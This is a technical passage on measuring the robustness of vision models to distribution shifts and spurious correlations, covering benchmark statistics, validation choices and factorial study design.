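In Alavi's simulations, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. When only half the training images were edited, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks trained on images with several added shortcuts also showed the predicted pattern. The example involves two spurious correlations. Jeon and colleagues exclude such pairs from their definition of concurrent shifts, so their tests could not detect this problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that such evaluations check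 mainly for known shortcuts, while a model may have come to rely on unknown ones.

Adversarial training can cause a similar conflict. It trains a model on inputs with small changes chosen to mislead it, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Earlier work had found that this can increase reliance on spurious features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when this happens. They trained a linear classifier on synthetic data with one core feature and one spurious feature. They then altered the data to mislead that classifier, trained a second one on the altered data, and tested both on data where the spurious feature was not correlated with the label.

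Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on the shifted data when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature. If the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to learn, training against attacks that limit the change to each input coordinate separately could improve accuracy. Training against attacks that limit the total size of the change brought no reliable improvement. They did not test this on real images, where it is hard to measure how easy each feature is to learn.

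### Gains that do carry over

Robustness to one image corruption often carries over to similar ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this by training one network on images with corruption A and another on images with corruption B. Their robustness score R is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is the average of two fractions:

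- the rise in R for B from training on A, divided by the rise from training on B itself
- the rise in R for A from training on B, divided by the rise from training on A itself

Negative averages count as zero. If training on noise improves robustness to blur by 0.1, and training on blur improves it by 0.4, then a quarter of the possible gain carries over from noise to blur.

They applied this to the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, a standard test. Different kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and corruptions that damage texture, such as noise, blur and pixelation, overlapped significantly with one another. But two other corruptions, one that paints over the edges of the image and one that covers a square somewhere inside it, did not overlap with any of the 15.

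The table shows how four networks known for robustness on ImageNet-C did on all of these. The scores are error rates relative to an older network's, so lower is better. The first column covers noise, blur and pixelation, and the second covers the rest of ImageNet-C, such as fog and changes in contrast.

| | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C | Painted edges | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
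| Standard network | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four improved on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. Outside that benchmark, three of the four did worse than the standard network. DeepAugment did best on ImageNet-C but worst on both new corruptions. Perhaps networks that rely less on texture depend more on large shapes, which can be hidden when a square of the image is covered, but Laugros and colleagues did not test this.

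In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for shared robustness on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 pre-trained networks and tested them on 172 pairs of source and shifted datasets. Among measures that need only source data, source accuracy best predicted accuracy on a shifted dataset. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was an even better predictor and added information that source accuracy did not provide, so some robustness is shared between shifts beyond general accuracy.

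This robustness carried over between datasets that had the same labels and often differed in related ways, such as several styles of drawing, so it is weaker evidence about whether robustness to a new style protects against a spurious correlation. Performance under artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks was less useful for predicting robustness to natural shifts, adding little beyond source accuracy.

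Augmentation did add robustness on average. When Wenzel and colleagues trained on full datasets, it reduced error by about 2.0 percentage points on shifted images but only 0.1 on source images. This difference partly addresses the earlier worry about Jeon and colleagues' results. But Wenzel and colleagues found no method that was best under every shift.

The same question arises for language models. In *Evaluating concurrent robustness of language models across diverse challenge sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2024) lightly fine-tune pre-trained models and evaluate them on several kinds of altered input together. This can show when training against one alteration makes a model worse at another.

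### Shared features and conflicting assumptions

One explanation for this mixture is that good general features help under most shifts, while methods conflict because each relies on its own assumption about the data. A network that already recognises shapes well has less need to use colour as a shortcut, and is more likely to recognise a shape in a new colour. This explanation fits the broad gains from pre-training and the predictive value of source accuracy. It also fits Jeon and colleagues' plots of features learned from CelebA, in which a vision transformer trained from scratch was sensitive to hair colour, which had been correlated with gender, and pre-training reduced this sensitivity. However, these plots cover only a few models and one dataset.

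The explanation also accounts for some of the conflicting results, such as why L2D worked with new staining but not with new cameras. It is consistent with Kaur and colleagues' theorem that no fixed constraint suits every shift.

Other conflicts are harder to attribute to a particular assumption. The feature-matching methods MMD, CORAL and DANN scored 3 to 4 points below ERM on Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset. The mix of species probably differs between locations, which would violate their assumption. But GroupDRO, which doesn't match features, lost 5.8 points on the same data. Mixup makes no assumption about which attribute is misleading, yet its effect in Kaur and colleagues' tests ranged from −6.9 to +27.7 points.

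Alavi's example is the clearest exception. Randomising the object is a valid edit there because the object is irrelevant to the label, but accuracy still falls because the edit leaves a second shortcut in place. A method whose assumption is correct can therefore still do harm if it deals with only some of the shifts in the data.

If pre-training improves performance under one shift, that is reasonable evidence that it will help under others, though Wiles and colleagues' results on natural data are a reason not to rely on this. A specialised method's gain under one shift is little evidence that it will help under a different kind, and if several shifts are likely to occur together, the method needs to be tested on the combination itself.

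## What benchmark studies across many methods and datasets can show

Studies that trained tens of thousands of models have reached different conclusions about the same methods. The number of models is a poor guide to how certain a result is, because a study can include many training runs but very few test images or datasets. The study by Jeon and colleagues is a good example to work through because they publish the size of every dataset they built.

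### How precise a single score is

If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen test images has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value. The table shows the formula's results for Jeon and colleagues' controlled test sets, for a model with a true accuracy of 75%.

| | Test images | Images per combination of attributes | Standard error (points) |
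|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 810 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Shapes3D | 1,280 | 5 | 1.2 |
| SmallNORB | 3,125 | 5 | 0.8 |
| CelebA | 800 | 50 | 1.5 |
| DeepFashion | 80 | 5 | 4.8 |

On the 80 DeepFashion test photographs, two equally good models could easily score 70% and 80%. A plain average gives all five datasets the same weight, so these photographs contribute more than three quarters of the average's sampling variance. Retraining the models with new random seeds doesn't reduce this variance, because the test images stay the same.

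Comparisons between two methods are more precise than this if both are tested on the same images, since only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If two models disagree on 12% of the DeepFashion images, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, compared with 6.8 points if each model were tested on a separate set of 80 images. Readers can calculate the smaller figure only if the researchers publish results for each image, or at least the rate of disagreement.

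### Source sets of different sizes

The source sets vary even more. The table gives the number of images in each.

| Shifts | dSprites | Shapes3D | SmallNORB | CelebA | DeepFashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,091 | 65 | 127 | 227 | 97 |
| Spurious correlation (SC) | 1,091 | 65 | 127 | 227 | 97 |
| Low-data drift (LDD) | 1,080 | 624 | 1,600 | 224 | 112 |
| Unseen data shift (UDS) | 1,080 | 192 | 500 | 224 | 96 |
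| SC and LDD | 1,091 | 158 | 324 | 227 | 99 |
| SC and UDS | 1,091 | 49 | 101 | 227 | 101 |
| LDD and UDS | 1,080 | 468 | 1,280 | 224 | 98 |
| All three | 1,091 | 119 | 259 | 227 | 92 |

Because of these differences, Jeon and colleagues compare shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA. In Shapes3D, for example, adding low-data drift to a spurious correlation raises the number of images from 65 to 158, and the extra data could hide the harm done by the second shift. DeepFashion's source sets are similar in size, but its test set is too small to add much to the comparison.

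The amount of training data can greatly change how harmful a correlation appears. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ERM on coloured digits with a model that uses grey digits and so can't rely on colour. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% on shifted data, 13 points below the grey-digit model. With 2,000 images, it scored 90.0%, 3 points below.

The 65 images in Shapes3D are consistent with one image for each of the 64 combinations that follow the correlation, plus one exception. If the 65 include the 20% of source data that Jeon and colleagues hold back for validation, there is a one-in-five chance that the exception isn't in the training data.

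Datasets with the same total number of images can still differ in the number of images per combination. In dSprites, the 1,080 images that follow the correlation cover 27 combinations, with 40 images each. Under unseen data shift, 1,080 images cover 54 combinations, with 20 each. A researcher can hold either the total or the number per combination constant, but not both. Equal totals seem the better default because people usually have a fixed amount of data. A smaller second experiment could check whether the choice matters.

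### Why 100,000 models are not 100,000 pieces of evidence

Most of the models Jeon and colleagues trained were repeats of the same method and source–target pair with a different seed, starting point or learning rate. About 20 trained methods, 165 pairs, three seeds and two starting points (random or pre-trained weights) give about 19,800 runs. Trying three learning rates brings this to about 59,400, not counting the tests with other dataset sizes. These repeats reduce the error from random starting weights and unlucky settings, but they can't show whether a result would hold on a sixth dataset.

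A standard formula for clustered data shows how little they add. If there are n results in total, m from each dataset, and results from the same dataset have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent results. Suppose we measure a method's gain over a baseline in 33 cases on each of five datasets, and ρ is 0.5. The 165 gains are then worth about 10 independent ones. With 20,000 results per dataset they would still be worth about 10, whereas adding a sixth dataset would raise the figure to about 12. The value of ρ is made up, but whatever it is, the total can't exceed the number of datasets divided by ρ.

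The three natural datasets show the same problem on a small scale. AutoAugment beat a pre-trained ResNet50 on them by 3.4, 0.4 and 3.8 points, and the reported margin on each score is below half a point. The average gain is 2.5 points, but if we treat the three as a sample of natural datasets, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 7.2. We can be fairly confident that AutoAugment helped on two of these datasets, but much less confident that it would help on a fourth natural dataset.

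The variation a study measures also depends on which steps researchers repeat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the hyperparameter search. Dong and colleagues tried the default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, then retrained only the best configuration with two more seeds, so their repeats measure variation from training but not from the search.

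Navarro and colleagues trained each driving model once per benchmark and attribute all differences to the shift. In their control experiment, a random split with no shift, miss rates and collision rates still changed by between −7% and +5% from the validation set to the test set, so a 5% change in the miss rate might not be a real effect of shift. Position errors changed by at most 1.3% in the control, so the 20% to 35% increases that the four main models showed on crowded scenes are probably real.

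### How the choice of settings affects the result

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, and researchers need data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing them. The table gives the assumption behind each rule and the accuracy of two methods on their version of the coloured digits.

| Data used to choose settings | Assumption about deployment | ERM | IRM |
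|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the source domains | The target resembles the source | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each source domain in turn, left out of training | The target is one more domain of the same general kind | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Labelled images from the target | Labelled target data are available in advance | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points with target validation but was 0.2 points worse with source validation. A paper reporting only one of these comparisons would be accurate but misleading. Averaged over seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any validation rule.

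Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit target validation to 20 settings per method, with no early stopping, and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark. Someone who has labelled target images could train on them. Target validation can still show whether a method has any good settings. Validating on a held-out source domain avoids using the target, but it requires enough domains. The coloured digits have three, so with one as the target and another held out, only one remains for training, and IRM needs at least two.

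Source validation can't detect a shortcut that works throughout the source data. Suppose one learning rate produces a model that uses colour and scores 99% on the validation images, and another produces a model that uses shape and scores 97%. Source validation selects the first, even if the target accuracies are 33% and 97%. On Shapes3D, the 20% that Jeon and colleagues hold back is only 13 images under a spurious correlation. Each image changes the validation accuracy by almost 8 points, so many settings will tie.

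For the natural datasets, they use the validation sets supplied with *WILDS*, which for the tumour slides come from a separate hospital. The rule therefore differs between parts of the study. Because Kaur and colleagues use data that resemble the target, a higher score in their study than in Jeon and colleagues' controlled tests is not evidence of a better method.

Choosing a prompt after seeing the test scores is a form of target validation, and it raises the reported score even if all the prompts are equally good. If the errors in their scores are independent, the best of three prompts will score on average 0.85 standard errors above its true accuracy, and the best of 20 will score 1.87 above. On DeepFashion, that is about 4 points for three prompts and 9 points for 20. The effect is smaller when the prompts are tested on the same images, because their errors are then correlated.

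A fairer procedure is to choose the kind of prompt for each dataset by its average score on the other datasets. Jeon and colleagues tried two general prompts and one written for each dataset. Applying this procedure to LLaVA-1.5's results on the five controlled datasets gives an average of 83.9%, compared with the 88.2% they report. Pre-trained networks with RandAugment (85.3%) and AutoAugment (85.9%) score higher than this, so LLaVA-1.5 no longer beats every trained method.

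### What goes into an average

Guessing gives 20% accuracy on SmallNORB's five classes, 25% on Shapes3D's four, 33% on dSprites' three, and 50% on CelebA and DeepFashion, so it averages about 36% on the controlled datasets. On the natural datasets, zero-shot CLIP-base averages 25.8%, and 16.7 of those points come from chance-level accuracy on the tumour slides.

One remedy is to rescale each score so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1:

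(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Rescaling scores relative to chance can change which method ranks first. On the natural datasets, pre-trained RandAugment averages 68.3% and L2D 68.2%. After rescaling, with chance defined as guessing each class equally often, L2D leads by 66.1 to 64.7. But rescaling has its own bias, because it doubles every difference on a two-class dataset. Results for each dataset are more informative than either average, since they show that L2D's lead comes entirely from the tumour slides.

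An average score also depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robot models under 22 kinds of disturbance and weights each kind equally. Ten affect the robot's vision and two affect the physical scene, so vision counts five times as much as the scene in the overall score. Adding five more kinds of blur could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

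An average over domains can hide complete failure in one of them. With source validation, all nine methods in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% on the coloured digits. Each average covers three tests. Colour usually indicates the right label in two of them and the wrong label in the third. Scores of 73%, 73% and 10% would average 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern of high accuracy in the first two tests and poor accuracy in the third.

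The same paper adds a fourth domain to the coloured digits. The worst score came much closer to the median when colour was reversed in the new domain too, but stayed far below it when the new domain had the usual colour link. How robust a method looks can therefore depend on whether any of its source domains resembles the hardest target.

Worst-group accuracy reveals such failures but is much noisier than average accuracy. DeepFashion has five test images for each of its 16 combinations, so a model that was 75% accurate on every combination would still have an 83% chance of scoring 40% or less on at least one. With CelebA's 50 images per combination, such a model's lowest score would typically be about 64%. One way to avoid this downward bias is to identify the worst group on half of the test images and measure its accuracy on the other half.

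A balanced test set can also favour a different model from the one that would do best in use. Suppose model A is 95% accurate when colour and shape go together as in the source data and 60% accurate otherwise, while model B scores 88% and 80%. With three colours and three shapes, a balanced test has the familiar pairing in a third of its images, so A scores 71.7% and B 82.7%. At a site where 90% of images have the familiar pairing, A scores 91.5% and B 87.2%. A is the better choice whenever that share exceeds 74%. If researchers publish accuracy for every combination, users can apply their own frequencies:

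expected accuracy = Σ (share of that combination at the site) × (accuracy on that combination).

Comparing only how much accuracy models lose under a shift can also mislead, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues therefore report two scores. "Quality" compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that uses neither the road map nor the other road users, and "stability" compares them with the same model's errors when there is no shift. On the test that removes irrelevant road users, the naive predictor was more stable than three of the four main models. But its best prediction of a road user's final position was off by 12.8 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for a model called Wayformer.

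### When target accuracy tracks source accuracy

Effective robustness depends on a pattern called accuracy on the line. When we plot models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points tend to fall on a rising line. Researchers usually transform both accuracies first with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

The pattern is common but not universal. Wenzel and colleagues saw a rising line in only some of their 172 pairs of datasets. In other pairs, models with nearly the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, every model failed on the target, or the two accuracies had no clear relation. They never saw target accuracy fall as source accuracy rose, and they recommend maximising source accuracy as a good general strategy.

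A model that exploits a spurious correlation gains accuracy on the source and should lose it on the target. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that if the best source models are also the best target models, the shortcut probably doesn't reduce accuracy on the target data. Such a benchmark can't show the benefit of removing the shortcut, which could explain why ERM does so well against methods designed to remove it. Salaudeen and colleagues find a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy in most of the leading benchmarks.

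Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients had a chest tube, which doctors insert as a treatment after diagnosis, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue. The model would do well at a second hospital where patients also had tubes, and so appear robust, but it would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural events that break such links, such as a pandemic.

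However, a rising line doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless. Suppose every model in a comparison classifies 30% of images by colour, which gives the right answer 99% of the time on the source and a third of the time on the target. The models classify the other images by shape, some more accurately than others.

| Accuracy when using shape | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78.7 | 59.0 |
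| 80 | 85.7 | 66.0 |
| 90 | 92.7 | 73.0 |

The two accuracies are perfectly correlated across the first three models, yet all three lose 19.7 points because of the shortcut. A fourth model that never used colour and was 90% accurate with shape would score 90% on both, well above the line. This benchmark can therefore reward a model for dropping the shortcut, even though results from the first three models don't show it. Before concluding that a benchmark is unsuitable, researchers should test models that differ in how much they rely on the suspected shortcut.

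The line can also result from averaging over different kinds of target images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of target images on which better source models do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images each one classified correctly. An optimiser then chose a fixed number of images to make the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on those images as negative as possible. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

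| Dataset | Target images or texts | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

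The correlation was +0.86 on all the chest X-rays together but −0.60 on the selected 77%. This doesn't contradict Wenzel and colleagues, who looked only at whole target sets.

Searching for images that produce a negative correlation will tend to find some, so the result needs checking. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the images using some of the models and tested the result on others. Random groups of images still showed the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected groups aren't just the hardest images. Some of the selected groups also share recognisable features. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tended to be centred and in daylight.

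These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that a shortcut is responsible. A negative correlation can also arise if two hospitals label borderline scans differently, because a model that has learned the first hospital's convention more accurately will score worse on those scans at the second. Editing the suspected cue, for example by removing the chest tube from an image, would be a more direct test.

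Spurious correlations also make it harder to estimate accuracy when the target data have no labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods for making such estimates and finds that they fail on datasets with a strong link between label and attribute. On the object categories of PACS, which lack such a link, the methods ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The two results come from different datasets, so the spurious correlation may not be the only cause of the gap. But some of these methods rely on a model's confidence, which can be very high even when the model uses a shortcut that no longer works.

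### Designing a study of three shifts

To measure how three shifts combine, a researcher needs a full factorial design with eight source sets: one with no shift, three with a single shift, three with a pair and one with all three. The target data stay the same, and each type of shift always acts on the same attribute. For example, colour could be tied to shape, big objects could be rare and purple backgrounds could be missing.

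Each shift is present in four of the sets and absent in the other four, so all eight scores help estimate its average effect. The design also shows whether the third shift changes how the other two interact, which single-shift tests cannot show.

Jeon and colleagues report average accuracy by shift and by number of shifts, but they could calculate the interactions between shifts from their existing results, at least on dSprites and CelebA. Their 33 cases per dataset, together with the unshifted source set, form six complete factorial designs, one for each way of assigning the three shifts to the three attributes.

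The baseline should have the same network, starting weights, tuning budget and training length as the methods it is compared with. This is easy to get wrong, as the mix of ResNet18 and ResNet50 on natural data shows. If a method uses attribute labels, at least one competing method should have them too.

A study should also test more than one severity, because models that look equally robust under a mild shift can differ greatly under a strong one. In Chen and colleagues' robot tests, the models π0.5 and TBD-VLA kept 67.0% and about 68% of their normal success rates under mild motion blur. Under strong blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5%, while TBD-VLA still kept about 68%.

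The study runs the same 40 tasks with the same five random seeds with and without each disturbance, so every altered run has a matching normal one. But it compares all 66 combinations of disturbance and severity with the same 200 normal runs, so any error in the normal success rate makes all 66 measured drops in success rate too large or all of them too small. At a normal success rate of 95%, the standard error is 1.5 points. The study applies one disturbance at a time, so it can't measure how disturbances interact.

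Testing every combination of the three shifts, with each either absent or at one of three severities, would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 source sets. A smaller plan is to test each shift separately first, to find a mild and a stronger version that both cause moderate losses, and then run one factorial with the mild versions and another with the stronger ones. The two factorials can share the set without shifts, so together they need 15 source sets.

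The number of test images depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference δ between two conditions with accuracy near p, the number needed in each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / δ².

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 80% accuracy, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,800 images per condition. An interaction combines four scores instead of two, which doubles the variance, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 5,600 images per condition. Detecting a 1.5-point effect takes four times as many images in either case.

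By this formula, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 18 points with DeepFashion's 80 test images and about 6 points with CelebA's 800. Using the same images in every condition makes considerably smaller differences detectable. If two models disagree on 12% of images, about 1,050 shared images are enough to detect a 3-point difference.

More test images don't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a 3-point difference takes about seven runs per condition, and detecting a 3-point interaction takes about fourteen, even with an unlimited test set. Jeon and colleagues used three, and although their six factorials per dataset add some repetition, this helps only if the interaction is similar whichever attributes shift.

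A study with many methods will also produce false positives. Comparing 20 methods with a baseline under seven combinations of shifts requires 140 comparisons, and about seven would pass a 5% significance test by chance if no method had any effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming a few main comparisons in advance and using a stricter threshold for the rest.

### A checklist for reading or designing a study

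- **Test data:** How many images are in each test set, and in the smallest group with its own score?
- **Source data:** Do all the shifts have the same number of training images, and how many exceptions does each spurious correlation have?
- **Repeats:** How many separate datasets support the claim, and did the researchers repeat the search for settings as well as the training?
- **Selection:** Which data did the researchers use to choose settings and prompts, and would a user have such data?
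- **Baseline:** Do all the methods have the same network, starting weights, tuning budget and attribute labels?
- **Earlier exposure:** Could the pre-training data already contain the supposedly new domain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for CLIP and drawings?
- **Averages:** Are there separate results for each dataset and group, with the chance level for each?
- **Shortcuts:** Does the target data penalise a model for using the suspected shortcut?
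- **Combinations:** Is there a score without any shift, with each shift alone and with every combination, at more than one severity?
- **Interaction:** Does the study report the interaction with a margin of error, and state which prediction it uses for the joint loss?
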